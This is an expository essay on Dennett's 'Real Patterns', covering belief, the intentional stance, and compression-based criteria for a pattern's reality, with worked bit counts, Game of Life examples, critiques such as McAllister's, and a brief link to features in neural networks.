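# Real patterns: compression, belief and the middle ground between instrumentalism and realism

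## What is disputed when people ask whether beliefs are real?

Philosophers of mind use "belief" to mean the attitude a person has when she takes something to be true. Belief doesn't require reflection; an ordinary adult believes that she has a head and that this is the 21st century, though she may go months without thinking about either. Philosophers class belief among the propositional attitudes, which are mental states directed at a proposition. A proposition is roughly what a sentence expresses; "snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the general form as "S A that P", where S is a subject, A is an attitude and P is a proposition. For example, Yifeng doubts that New York City will exist in four hundred years, while someone else may hope, fear or believe the same thing.

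Desire is the other attitude that matters here. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* distinguishes belief-like attitudes from desire-like ones by their direction of fit. A belief should match the world, and the believer is mistaken when it doesn't. A desire has the opposite direction of fit, so someone who wants sunshine and gets rain isn't mistaken.

Beliefs and desires together predict actions. Suppose Ana is about to leave the house. If you attribute to her the belief that it will rain, the belief that an umbrella keeps rain off, and the desire to stay dry, you can predict, without knowing anything about her neurons, that she will take her umbrella. Without that desire, the same beliefs no longer support the prediction. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) makes this point in *Intentional Systems* with the example of a man standing under a tree.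 His standing there is evidence that he believes it is raining only if he wants to stay dry, and evidence that he wants to stay dry only if he believes the tree will shelter him. Asking him helps only if he wants to tell the truth. An observer therefore always tests a combination of beliefs and desires rather than a single belief.

Philosophers call this everyday practice folk psychology, and hardly anyone doubts that it is useful. Experimenters can manipulate beliefs separately from the facts. *Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini 2025), an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, describes a design with four groups of smokers. Some get nicotine and some don't, and within each condition some are right about what they are getting and some are wrong. Believing they were getting nicotine reduced smokers' cravings more than actually getting it. This result leaves open what the smokers'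 belief is. It might be a particular structure in the brain, or it might be a fact about how the whole person is disposed to behave.

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes two views that people tend to take of belief. On the first, asking whether someone believes there is milk in the fridge is like asking whether she has a virus. There is an internal fact that outsiders can guess at, and a good enough physiology could settle it even if she refused to talk. On the second, it is like asking whether she has style or talent, where a sensible answer begins with "well, it depends what you're interested in". Dennett grants that no serious theorist holds either view in so simple a form, but he objects to the assumption that people must choose between them.

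### The three stances

Dennett's solution starts with the question of how one could predict what a system will do next. His 1971 example is a chess-playing computer, seen from its opponent's point of view.

The opponent could take the *physical stance*. She would establish the machine's physical state and apply the laws of nature, tracing the energy of each keystroke through the circuits until type hits paper. This is possible in principle, but no one could do it in practice. She could instead take the *design stance*, ignoring what the machine is made of and following the instructions in its program. That is far quicker, but it assumes that nothing breaks. Predicting what an alarm clock does when full of liquid helium, an example from the 1981 paper, requires the physical stance. According to Dennett, the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complicated for their own designers to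 predict from the design stance. That leaves the *intentional stance*, in which she treats the machine as a rational agent that wants to win and knows where the pieces are, works out the best move, and expects the machine to make it. This relies on a large extra assumption, that the machine not only works as designed but is also designed well.

Dennett later turned the intentional stance into something close to a procedure. The predictor treats the object as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then predicts that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs. As a rule of thumb for beliefs, Dennett suggests attributing every truth that bears on the system's interests and that its experience has made available. False beliefs need a special explanation, such as a trusted friend who was misinformed,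 or a trick of the light that made someone see a snake on the barstool. The procedure applies to more than people. If a mouse can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another, we know which way it will go without having studied mice in mazes.

One objection is that the intentional stance applies to everything. Dennett concedes that a lectern behaves exactly like a rational agent who believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. He does not count the lectern as a believer because the attribution gives us no new predictions. We already knew that the lectern would stay put, and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. With people, animals and chess computers, the stance yields predictions that we have no other practical way of getting.

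### Objective, but visible from one stance only

That reply makes the worry worse in one respect. If a thing counts as a believer because *we* can't predict it otherwise, then belief seems to be a fact about our limitations.

The 1971 paper does little to dispel this impression. Dennett writes that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to predict it. He says that doubts about whether the chess computer "really" has beliefs are misplaced, because his definition never claimed that it did. He adds that the things ascribed to it could be called "Intentional whatnots" and the predictions would be the same. A reader could fairly take this for instrumentalism, the view that belief talk is a useful tool for prediction and need not describe anything real.

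By 1981 Dennett was claiming much more. He called belief "a perfectly objective phenomenon", but said an observer can discern it only by adopting the intentional stance, and can confirm it only by checking how well the stance predicts. Observers can choose whether to adopt the stance, but whether it then works is not up to them. He counted any system whose behaviour the stance predicts reliably and extensively as a believer in the fullest sense.

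The test case for this combination came from the philosopher Robert Nozick. He imagined Martians who can predict human behavior from physics alone, particle by particle, without attributing beliefs to us, just as an engineer can predict a thermostat without attributing beliefs to it. The case raises the question of whether we would still be believers from the Martians' point of view. Dennett answers that the Martians would be missing something that is there. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians can predict every movement of his fingers on the telephone. But a vast number of other finger movements, or a different broker, would have had the same effect on the market. If the Martians don't see that all of these are ways of placing the same order, they have missed a real pattern.

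He adds a prediction contest in which a Martian and a human watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone in her kitchen. Her husband says he will be home within the hour and is bringing the boss to dinner, and she asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will soon pull up with two people, one carrying wine. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after computing many other events, including the braking that prevents a collision at an intersection five miles away, so the human's success looks like magic to him.

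Dennett himself points out a flaw in the story, since a Martian who competes against an Earthling must already treat her as someone with beliefs and a wish to win. Another difficulty is that the Martians make no false predictions, and could presumably work out, one case at a time, what would have happened had the broker dialled differently. They lack only a way of grouping the cases. Dennett takes the grouping to be a fact about the world that they have overlooked. Someone who thinks that grouping is only a convenience for creatures with limited brainpower will not be persuaded without an argument about what makes a pattern real.

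The same paper distinguishes two claims. The first is that the intentional stance picks out a real pattern in behaviour, which Dennett regards as confirmed beyond serious doubt. The second is that another pattern inside the brain, with roughly the same structure, produces the pattern in behaviour. This second claim is the hypothesis of a language of thought, an inner system of representations with word-like parts and grammar-like rules for combining them. In 1981 Dennett expected some version of the hypothesis to prove correct, provided one allowed "great latitude" in weakening the basic claim, but he objected to treating it as inevitable. In his view, Mrs Gardner would still believe that her husband was on his way home even if her brain turned out to contain no such system.

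### Are centres of gravity real?

Dennett had for years compared beliefs to centres of gravity to argue that beliefs could be objective without being things in the head. An object's centre of gravity is, for ordinary purposes, the average position of its matter, weighted by mass. It is a mathematical point with no colour or mass of its own, and it can lie where there is no matter, as in the hole of a doughnut. Yet whether a loaded lorry tips over on a bend depends on where its centre of gravity is.

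In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) reports two opposing criticisms of his comparison between beliefs and centres of gravity. Peter Smith, reviewing one of Dennett's books, thought centres of gravity were obviously useful fictions. He said it is strictly false that the attraction between the Earth and the Moon involves two point masses, though this is good enough for many calculations. Fred Dretske thought centres of gravity were obviously real. He agreed that the Earth pulls on every part of the Moon, but said the resultant force, the vector sum of all those pulls, acts through a point.

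Smith raises a stronger objection, that comparing beliefs to centres of gravity misrepresents Dennett's view. If a centre of gravity is an approximation, then a more accurate statement is available that doesn't mention it. By analogy, belief talk would be a rough version of some better description that doesn't mention beliefs. But Dennett insists that the intentional stance reveals a real pattern that other descriptions miss.

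In reply, Dennett separates two questions. The first is whether abstract objects exist at all. On that question, a centre of gravity has the same metaphysical standing as many worthless but precisely defined objects, such as "Dennett's lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere that could enclose every sock he has ever lost. The second is which abstract objects are useful for describing real forces and properties, as the centre of gravity is and the sock centre is not. Only the second question helps with beliefs, but it leaves rather vague what counts as useful. Dennett also admits that philosophers will need more than an analogy to persuade them that his middle position isn't just an evasion. In 1991 he adds the criterion that a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data shorter than listing them item by item.

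### Five positions

The dispute is narrower once the metaphysics of abstract objects is set aside. Dennett asks whether beliefs are *as real as* electrons or centres of gravity, whatever the truth about those may be. He arranges five philosophers by their answers. The table applies their positions, as he describes them, to Ana and her umbrella.

| Philosopher | Dennett's label | What exists when Ana believes that it will rain |
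|---|---|---|
| Jerry Fodor | Industrial-strength Realism, with a capital R | A sentence-like structure in her brain that means that it will rain and helps to cause what she does. Beliefs are things in the head, like cells or viruses. |
| Donald Davidson | Regular-strength realism | A pattern in her behaviour that an interpreter can find. Two good interpretations differ only as Fahrenheit differs from Celsius. |
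| Daniel Dennett | Mild realism | A pattern in her behaviour, but two interpreters may find patterns that conflict, and both may be real. |
| Richard Rorty | Milder-than-mild irrealism | A shared way of talking about Ana. The pattern is only in the eyes of the beholders. |
| Paul Churchland | Eliminative materialism | Activity in her brain, and no beliefs. Neuroscience will find a better pattern, and people will drop this one. |

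Dennett says that all five accept folk psychology as a highly reliable way to predict people. This is true of Churchland, who praises its power even though he expects something to replace it. It is less clearly true of Rorty, since Dennett himself suggests that Rorty might attribute folk psychology's apparent success to mutual encouragement among the people who use it. Dennett replies that this would leave nothing to distinguish folk psychology from astrology, whose patterns people have got rich by selling but never by betting on.

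Fodor thinks there are beliefs and Churchland thinks there are not, but they agree that the answer depends on what is inside the head. If science finds inner structures that match our talk of beliefs, Fodor is right, and if it finds something quite different that predicts people much better, Churchland is. Dennett thinks both claim more than the evidence supports. For him and Davidson, the right pattern in a person's behaviour is enough for that person to have beliefs, so no discovery about the brain's wiring could by itself show that the person has none.

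The name for this middle ground is a smaller matter, though it has caused plenty of confusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classifies the 1991 paper under "soft instrumentalism", the view that beliefs are real only in the way that the equator is. There is no line on the ground in the Congo, but it is still true that the country lies on the equator. Dennett declines to choose between "instrumentalism" and "realism" because he thinks his view is clearer than either label.

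### The same question inside a neural network

None of these philosophers could inspect everything that went on inside a believer. Researchers who study language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text, come much closer. A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units joined by adjustable connections, and the list of numbers that a layer produces for a given input is that layer's *activation*. A *feature* is a direction or component in those activations that tracks some property of the input or output. In the simplest case, a researcher multiplies each number in the list by a fixed weight and adds up the results. If the total is high whenever the text is in French and low otherwise, she has found a feature for French. With access to the whole network, she can inspect every number and repeat every calculation, roughly as Nozick's Martian could. But the numbers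 aren't labelled with what they represent, so when she says that the network represents the text as French, she may have identified a working part of the network, as Fodor would require of a belief, a pattern that is real because it supports good predictions, or just a summary she finds convenient.

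## How does compression make a pattern objective?

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett tries out his answer on printed dots before he applies it to people. He thinks that if a middle position is demonstrably right about something so simple, it is at least possibly right about minds, though he doesn't claim that the dots prove anything about beliefs.

### Six frames of dots

Dennett prints six frames, labelled A to F, each with ten rows of ninety dots. The program that made them filled every row by repeating ten black dots and then ten white ones, which gives five black bars with white gaps between them. Dennett calls this pattern *bar code*. The program also flipped some dots at random, from black to white or white to black. It flipped 1% of the dots in frame D, where the bars are nearly perfect, 10% in B, 25% in A and C, and 33% in E. In frame F it flipped half of them, and nobody can see any bars.

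Dennett tests whether bar code is really there in a given frame by asking how much information it would take to send the frame to someone else, so the answer doesn't depend on anyone's eyesight. The crudest method is the *bit map*, which gives the colour of each dot in turn. Each dot is either black or white and takes one bit, so a frame of 900 dots takes 900 bits. A bit map uses more bits than necessary for a frame with a regular pattern, but it works for every frame, including one with no pattern.

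The mathematician Gregory Chaitin had used the same idea to define randomness. On his definition, a series of digits is random if the smallest program that can specify it is about as long as the series itself. For Dennett, conversely, a pattern exists in some data, and is real, if there is a description of the data more efficient than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". Frame D easily meets this condition. Describing it as ten rows of ninety dots, with ten black followed by ten white and so on, except for dots 57, 88 and a few more, takes far fewer than 900 bits.

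Dennett includes the proviso about concocting because what people notice depends on how the data are presented. He imagines someone rewriting frame B in hexadecimal notation, where a single symbol (0 to 9, then A to F) stands for each group of four dots. Without noise, the bar code would begin FFC00FFC00, and a patient reader might still spot the pattern. But with 10% of the dots flipped, about a third of the symbols are wrong, and one flipped dot turns F into 7, B, D or E, none of which is obviously one dot away from F. A human reader can no longer see the bars, although the bits are the same as in frame B.

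Whether someone sees a pattern depends on their knowledge as well as on the format. Expert chess players can take in a position from a real game at a glance and recall it later, but they do much worse when the same pieces are placed at random. Novices find both boards equally hard. Dennett thinks the experts have learned to see something that was on the board all along. He still links patterns loosely to observers, since he thinks a pattern is by definition a candidate for recognition, but no actual observer has to recognize it.

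### Why names don't count

If the only frames are A to F, the sender could cheat by transmitting just the letter "F", which looks much shorter than 900 bits.

Dennett deals with this in a footnote. A method of description has to cover every possible frame, and there are 2^900 of them. If each frame has its own name, some names will be 900 bits long, as long as the bit map itself. The letter "F" worked as a short description only because the receiver already had the six frames.

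Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, a guide to choosing hypotheses by how much they compress the data, makes the same point about coin tosses. After the tosses, anyone can design a code in which that sequence has the codeword "1". Someone who must choose the code beforehand can't fit it to the result. There are only two codewords of one bit, four of two bits, eight of three bits and so on, so most sequences must have long ones. The chance of saving more than k bits on fair coin tosses is at most 1 in 2^k. For 20 bits that is less than one in a million, and for 50 bits less than one in a quadrillion. An observer who chose the code in advance and still saves 50 bits has found something in the data that doesn't come from her choice of code.

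### What the exceptions cost

"Bar code, except for these dots" is an example of a *two-part code*. The first part states a hypothesis H, and the second gives whatever else the receiver needs in order to recover the data D exactly. The description length is the sum of the two:

L(H) + L(D|H)

Gładziejewski (2025) uses this sum in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction* to restate Dennett's idea in calculable terms. Grünwald illustrates the sum with a curve drawn through scattered points. A straight line takes few numbers to state but misses most of the points, while a wiggly enough curve passes through all of them but takes about as many numbers to state as there are points. A curve between these extremes usually gives the shortest total.

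For the frames, most of the cost is in the second part. Take frame A, and suppose the sender and receiver know that one dot in four departs from bar code. An efficient code spends −log₂ P bits on an event of probability P, so that common events are cheap. A dot that follows bar code has probability 0.75 and costs 0.415 bits. A flipped dot has probability 0.25 and costs 2 bits. (Fractions of a bit make sense here because the code covers the frame as a whole.) With 675 dots of the first sort and 225 of the second, the bill is 280 + 450 = 730 bits. In general, if noise flips a fraction p of n dots, the exceptions cost about n·H(p) bits, where

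H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A less careful sender might list the position of every flipped dot. Each position is a number up to 900, which takes about 9.8 bits (log₂ 900) to specify.

| Dots flipped | Frame | Exceptions | Efficient code (bits) | List of positions (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | D | 9 | 73 | 88 |
| 10% | B | 90 | 422 | 883 |
| 25% | A, C | 225 | 730 | 2,208 |
| 33% | E | 297 | 823 | 2,915 |
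| 50% | F | 450 | 900 | 4,416 |

The sender must also describe the pattern itself. If the two parties have agreed on a code for striped frames, she needs about 10 bits for the width of the stripes, 1 for the starting colour and 10 for the number of exceptions. Frame A then takes about 750 bits, well below the bit map's 900, so bar code is real in frame A. Frame F takes about 920. Dennett says that describing F as bar code would on average be "trivially longer" than the bit map, which is right if the code is efficient.

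If the exceptions are given as a list of positions, frame F takes nearly five times as many bits as the bit map, and frame A more than twice as many. Even for frame B, the list would be only 17 bits shorter than the bit map, which isn't quite enough room to describe the stripes. Yet Dennett appears to use such a list when he describes frame A as bar code with the exceptions "7, 8, 11, . . .". A lot therefore depends on his remark about frame D that the sender must encode the expression suitably.

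The waste comes from the order of the list. The receiver doesn't need the 225 positions in any particular order, but a list specifies one, which takes about 1,440 bits. Numbering all the ways of choosing 225 dots out of 900 and sending the number of the right one takes only about 725 bits in total. *Approximation of the Two-Part MDL Code* calculates the length of the second part of a description this way, as the logarithm of the number of ways to choose d items out of m. A pattern can therefore be missed if the code is inefficient, so one failed attempt at compression is only weak evidence that there is no pattern.

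### The shortest program

Dennett's criterion covers all descriptions, including those nobody has thought of, so it needs a definition of "description". The usual choice is to treat descriptions as computer programs. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that prints the sequence and then halts.

Grünwald compares three sequences of 10,000 bits. The first repeats 0001, and a single line of code can print it. The second comes from tossing a fair coin, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the sequence can print it. The third has about four times as many 0s as 1s but is otherwise haphazard, and a program can use that imbalance to compress it by slightly more than a quarter. A sequence can also look as haphazard as coin tosses and still be highly compressible. For example, a short program can generate as many digits of π as anyone wants.

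The length of the shortest program for some data depends on the programming language, but only within a limit, so the measure isn't entirely arbitrary. Kolmogorov, Chaitin and Ray Solomonoff independently proved in the 1960s that, for any two general-purpose languages, these lengths differ by at most a constant that is the same for all data. This is because one can write an interpreter for the first language in the second and put it in front of any program. The interpreter is the same length for 900 bits of data as for 900 million. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) extends this result to two-part codes by proving that some of them are universal, meaning that no other two-part code is shorter by more than a constant on any data.

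For a frame of 900 dots, though, the constant can decide whether a description is shorter than the bit map. The phrase "ten rows of ninety: ten black followed by ten white" has 51 characters, which is 408 bits at the usual eight bits each. If the sender states the pattern this way, frames D and B still take fewer bits than the bit map, but A, C and E don't. A sceptic could fairly complain that the bar code pattern in frame A is then real for people who have a special code for stripes but not for people who write English.

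Dennett asks only for *some* shorter description, and the stripe code provides one, but this answer is a little too easy because whoever designed the code was expecting stripes. A better answer starts from Dennett's remark that a frame is a window on an indefinitely larger world of data. The sender transmits the 408-bit English phrase only once, while at 25% noise she saves about 0.19 bits on every dot. If the frame were two and a half times as large, the savings would cover the length of the phrase. At 33% noise the frame would have to be more than five times as large, and at 50% no size is enough. So the choice of language matters less as the data grow, but for a short stretch of data there may be no answer that holds in every language. Grünwald gives this as one reason why statisticians don't use Kolmogorov complexity directly.

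His other reason is that nobody can compute it. No program can return, for every set of data, the shortest program that prints it. Finding a description shorter than the data shows that a pattern exists, but because of this limit, failing to find one doesn't in general show that there is none.

This is rather awkward for what Dennett says about frame F. He generated the noise with a computer's random number generator, and he points out in another footnote that such generators aren't properly random, because a short subroutine produces the whole series. Bar code, the subroutine and its starting number would therefore fully describe frame F, and for a large enough frame that description is far shorter than the bit map. By Dennett's criterion, frame F would then contain a real pattern, with bar code as part of its description, even though nobody can see it. Dennett wants to take seriously the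 thought that an "indiscernible pattern" is a contradiction in terms, but his criterion supports at most the claim that a pattern must be discernible in principle, perhaps only by someone who guessed the subroutine.

Another problem is that even the shortest description doesn't separate the pattern from the noise. *Algorithmic causal structure emerging through compression* (2025) presents a proof that Kolmogorov complexity is a two-part code, in which one part specifies a computing machine and the other gives the input on which that machine prints the data. The machine is supposed to contain the regularities, and the input everything else. In Kolmogorov's version, the first part specifies a set of possible data and the second identifies the actual data within that set. For frame A, the set could be all frames that differ from bar code in exactly 225 dots. Specifying the set takes few bits,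 and identifying frame A within it takes 725.

*Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) points out that a set with only one member, the actual frame, always achieves the minimum total. The second part then needs no bits, because the first part already specifies the whole frame, and every stray dot counts as part of the pattern. To avoid this, one can look among the descriptions that are *nearly* as short as possible for one with a simple first part. For frame A, then, the bit count establishes that there is some pattern, but identifying the pattern as bar code and the rest as noise also requires a preference for simplicity.

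### Jones and Brown bet on the next dot

People often don't want an exact copy. To someone who cares only that a frame is bar code with 25% noise, A and C show the same pattern. Someone else may want to remove the noise, as a copy editor corrects typing errors.

The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* notes that compression is much easier when copies can be inexact, since randomness is highly compressible if only its statistics matter. For example, one can model coin tossing by tossing a coin. But "bar code with 50% noise" and "polka dots with 50% noise" are both short and describe exactly the same frames, so the brevity of an inexact description is no evidence that the bars are there. A description's length can be fairly compared with the bit map's only if the description restores every dot.

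In Dennett's main example of people wanting different things from the same data, Jones and Brown watch a series of dots and bet on the colour of the next one. Jones uses the bar code pattern and expects to be wrong a third of the time, as in frame E. Brown uses a much more complicated rule that captures some regularity in what Jones treats as noise, and he is wrong only 5% of the time. Brown says that his pattern is the real one and Jones's is a mere appearance. Jones replies that he would be broke if his pattern were an illusion.

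Grünwald describes compression as formally equivalent to a kind of probabilistic prediction, and a simple bet shows how. Suppose a gambler bets on the colour of each dot in a bit map, and a bookmaker pays two for one on either colour. Before each dot, the gambler divides all his money between black and white in proportion to the probabilities he assigns them. If the colour to which he gave probability P comes up, his money is multiplied by 2P. After n dots he has 2^(n−L) times his original money, where L is the sum of −log₂ P over the dots. L is also the number of bits he would need to describe the dots, so each bit he saves below n doubles his money.

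Jones needs 823 bits to encode the 900 dots and doubles his money 77 times. Brown needs 258 bits and doubles his 642 times. Brown's total description is also shorter, unless his rule takes more than 565 bits more to state than Jones's. So Brown may well be right that his pattern is better, but he is wrong to call Jones's a mere appearance. Grünwald sides with Brown about the noise. On Grünwald's account, calling data noisy means only that one's current model doesn't compress them, and another model might.

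Jones also says he may get as rich as Brown, because his rule is so easy that he can place more bets. With these error rates, he would have to place more than eight bets for every one of Brown's. Whether he can do that depends on how long Brown's calculations take. Description length doesn't measure that time or how much harm a mistake does.

Dennett thinks that biological and cultural evolution have made most of these trade-offs for us. He borrows an example from the philosopher William Wimsatt, in which an insect-eating bird tracks insects one by one, while an anteater averages over the area where the ants are. Scientists make the trade deliberately. Engineers use Newton's mechanics where Einstein's would be more accurate, and economists assume perfectly rational buyers and sellers. Gładziejewski separates the two issues in much the same way, arguing that the observer's aims and limits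 affect which program she should use, but not whether or how well a program captures a regularity. The dispute is harder to settle when Dennett has Jones and Brown interpret a person instead of betting on dots.

### Gliders, eaters and a game of chess

Dots on a page don't change, so Dennett's next example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It is a grid of square cells, each on or off, and time advances in ticks. Each cell has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. If exactly two of them are on, the cell stays as it is at the next tick. If exactly three are on, the cell will be on, whatever it was before. Otherwise it will be off.

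That one rule is the entire physics of the Life world. Nothing in that world is hidden, and an observer who knows which cells are on can work out every later tick with certainty. In Dennett's terms, the physical stance predicts the Life world perfectly.

A square block of four cells never changes. Three cells in a row become three in a column and then a row again, for as long as nothing disturbs them. The *glider* is a group of five cells that changes shape four times, reappearing one cell further along a diagonal. Nothing moves at the level of cells, because a cell is just a fixed place that is on or off, but gliders are objects that travel and keep their identity while changing shape. A configuration called an *eater* can destroy a glider in four ticks and then repair itself. Dennett asks whether the motion is real or only apparent. He invites anyone who prefers to say that there are only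 patterns of cell states to admit that the patterns, at least, are real.

A bit map of 200 ticks on a 100 by 100 grid, empty except for one glider, takes two million bits. Describing the same history by the glider's starting position, shape and direction takes about 18 bits, plus a fixed number of bits to explain what a glider is.

That comparison overstates the glider's advantage, however, because Conway's rule also compresses the history. Given the rule and the starting grid, which takes at most 10,000 bits, a computer can regenerate every tick without any concept of a glider. The concept still allows a shorter description of the starting grid, and it makes prediction faster. Someone who thinks in gliders can say straight away that this one will be 50 cells further along its diagonal after 200 ticks, without working through each tick. But she may be wrong, because generalisations about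 gliders and eaters hold only "usually", or as long as nothing gets in the way, and a stray bit of debris can make them fail.

The shortcut saves an enormous amount of work in larger configurations. The Life grid can in principle hold a universal Turing machine, which can carry out any computation if it has the right program. Streams of gliders can serve as its tape. The writer William Poundstone calculated that a self-reproducing machine containing a universal Turing machine would need around 10^13 cells. With cells a millimetre wide, the screen would be about three kilometres across, and anyone far enough away to see all of it would see only a hazy glow.

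Dennett supposes that a configuration like this is playing chess against itself. An observer could predict it cell by cell. She could save some effort by thinking in gliders and eaters, and more by thinking in symbols and machine states. Or she could take the intentional stance, work out white's best move, and predict that the stream of gliders that stands for "rook takes queen" will emerge next. She might be wrong, because the program may play badly or debris may break the machine. To find this pattern, she has to hypothesize that the configuration is a chess player, as a cryptographer has to hypothesize about a cipher, because she can't see it just by looking at the display.

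She also has to decide which streams stand for which moves before she makes her prediction. If she decided afterwards that whatever appeared meant "rook takes queen", she would be using the trick with the proper names again. If she keeps to these rules, she can't control whether her predictions come true.

Dennett calls the scale of compression here "stupendous". He compares finding white's best move in one's head with calculating a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks. This is a saving of effort, whereas with the frames he was counting the bits needed to restore every dot. A chess position takes fewer than 250 bits to write down, but it leaves the state of nearly every cell undetermined unless one also has the machine's complete layout. The two kinds of saving often go together, but the frames demonstrate only the saving in bits. *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns*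 (2022) argues on different grounds, based on the practice of data science, that Dennett's view of high-level models as compressed records of fine-grained behaviour faces problems.

### From dots to people

According to Dennett, the intentional stance saves as much computation in our world as in the Life world. Anyone can predict that a person will duck if you throw a brick at him. Predicting it from physics would mean tracing photons from the brick to his eye and chemical signals from his optic nerve to the nerves that move his muscles, and Dennett thinks this will always be intractable.

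The saving is hard to deny, but Dennett doesn't give a bit count for people, and it isn't obvious how to make one. The data for a frame are its 900 dots, but for a person, someone has to decide what the data are. They could be the positions of atoms, the movements of limbs, or descriptions like "he ducked", which already combine many movements. How much the belief that a brick is coming compresses the data depends on that choice. The dots show that a pattern can be objective even if few observers notice it. Dennett cites the success of everyday prediction as evidence that people's behaviour contains such a pattern, but he doesn't measure it.

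Dennett uses dots to show that a pattern needn't come from a mechanism of the same shape. For a second set of frames, he scattered black dots around five positions across the page, more thinly further from each one, so that there were no edges. Then he repeatedly dropped a slit three dots high onto the frame at random and gave the three dots the colour of the majority. After enough rounds, fairly sharp bars appeared. On close inspection, some edges are a dot or so out of place, which the original program almost never produces. Dennett argues that even someone who knows this can reasonably go on describing the frame as bar code. Fodor, by contrast, expects a clean pattern inside the head to explain the noisy one outside, as the clean printing instruction explains frames A to F.

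Several readers of a draft of *Real Patterns* took Dennett to mean that beliefs have no causal powers. He replies in a footnote that their idea of causation was too simple. Anyone who finds a predictive pattern of this kind, he says, has found a causal power, meaning a difference in the world that makes a later difference. One can test for it by changing one thing and watching another. For example, a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, because it more reliably produces a particular belief in New Yorkers. Changing the colour of the letters will matter less than changing what the sign means. One could add that "Lunch is on us" would presumably work about as well, though its letters look quite different.

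"Thereby" is unjustified if it covers prediction in general. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause one. Similarly, frame A contains a real pattern, but that alone doesn't make bar code a cause of anything. The second half of Dennett's formula, about changing one thing and watching another, is what supports the causal claim. The restaurant sign only partly meets this test, because the owner changes the sign and we infer the belief. The experiment on smokers that Mandelbaum and Ballarini describe comes closer, because the experimenters varied the belief separately from the nicotine. The test works whether or not the belief is a separate object in the smoker's brain.

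## Is compressibility enough to make a pattern real?

Dennett's criterion is easy to meet, because it requires only that some description of the data, in some language, be shorter than the bit map. Critics have found patterns that meet it but that hardly anyone would call real.

### Made-to-order languages

Choosing a suitable language can make even a random frame of dots compressible. The shortest descriptions of a frame in two general-purpose languages differ in length by at most a constant, but there is no limit to how large that constant can be. Suppose someone adds to an ordinary programming language a one-character command that prints a particular random frame. She can still write every program she could write before, but the frame now has a very short description, so by Dennett's criterion it contains a pattern.

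Dennett's rule against proper names doesn't exclude this trick, because her language covers every possible frame. Grünwald's rule that one must choose the code before seeing the data would exclude it, but Dennett has no such rule.

But an interpreter for her language, written in the ordinary one, has to contain the whole frame, so the constant in this case is about 900 bits. *Real patterns and indispensability* (Suñé and Martínez, 2019) reports the usual remedy, which is to allow only languages that run on a small enough machine. If the interpreter takes 300 bits, nobody can hide a 900-bit frame in it, but someone could still design it to favour stripes over spots. Describing frame E as bar code saves only about 56 bits, so even a small bias could decide whether the bars in E count as real.

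This matters less for folk psychology as a whole than for a single frame. The concepts of belief and desire may take many bits to explain, but we explain them once and then apply them to everyone we meet. It matters more for a belief that someone holds for half a minute and acts on once. The evidence for that belief alone is very little data, and attributing the belief is reasonable only because the same concepts have worked so often elsewhere.

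### Coincidences

If we search enough data, we are also likely to find some that meets the criterion by chance. Suppose a million people each toss a fair coin twenty times. About one of them should get alternating heads and tails, starting with heads. Her tosses take 20 bits to list, but in a language with a short word for "alternating" they might take five. By Dennett's criterion they contain a real pattern. Yet the alternation is a coincidence, and anyone who uses it to bet on her next toss will do no better than chance.

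The best reply is that the woman's twenty tosses came from a larger set of twenty million. A sender who uses the alternation to shorten a description of the whole set has to say whose tosses alternate. Picking out one person in a million takes about 20 bits, which is all the alternation would have saved.

This reply depends on knowing how many places someone looked. The Santa Fe Institute gives the example of researchers who put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and found a signal that correlated with social perspective-taking. They meant to warn neuroscientists about over-interpreting data. A brain scan contains thousands of small regions, and some will match almost any task by chance. A reader who sees only the matching region can't tell that the match is a coincidence.

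### Does every data set contain every pattern?

The philosopher of science James McAllister thinks the problem is much worse than a few coincidences. McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, points out that one can write any data set E as the sum of any pattern A of the same length and a remainder:

E = A + R

The remainder R is what is left after subtracting A from E. Frame A, for example, is bar code with some dots flipped, and also a portrait of Napoleon with rather more flipped.

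Scientists often find several useful patterns in the same data. McAllister's example is the height of the sea surface. The sea is about twenty kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles, because the Earth rotates. It is about 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka, because mass is unevenly distributed inside the Earth. It is 0.2 metres higher at the Pacific end of the Panama Canal than at the Atlantic end, and oceanographers explain differences on that scale by tides, currents, winds and water density. Someone who studies one of these patterns treats the others as noise.

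Compressibility seems to separate these patterns from Napoleon, since describing frame A as a flawed portrait of him would take more bits than the bit map. McAllister replies that how much a pattern compresses the data depends partly on the noise, which has nothing to do with whether the pattern is real. Suppose a structure in the world causes pattern P in some data, and P compresses the data better than a bogus pattern Q does. An experimenter could keep that structure and change the other causes until Q compresses the new data better than P, and compressibility would then pick out the wrong pattern.

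Dennett's own frames illustrate half of this argument. Mentioning the bars shortens the description of frame D but not of frame F, although the same program printed them in both. If a "real" pattern is one that reveals a cause, compressibility is an unreliable test of whether a pattern is real.

Dennett, though, calls a pattern "real" if the data contain an order that someone could use, so he can say that F contains no bars even though the program tried to print some. The other half of the argument is weaker. If an experimenter arranges the causes so carefully that Q becomes the best description of the new data, then those causes have put Q there, and it is hard to see why Q is still bogus.

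McAllister concludes that all patterns are real. He argues that the world causes the whole of a data set, so every component of it must also have causes, or the total would be undetermined. This doesn't follow. You can write a bank balance of £5 as £100 minus £95 even if nobody paid in £100. Similarly, if you subtract the Napoleon pattern from the sea-level data, the remainder contains a negative copy that exactly cancels it, so the total is fully determined without a cause for either.

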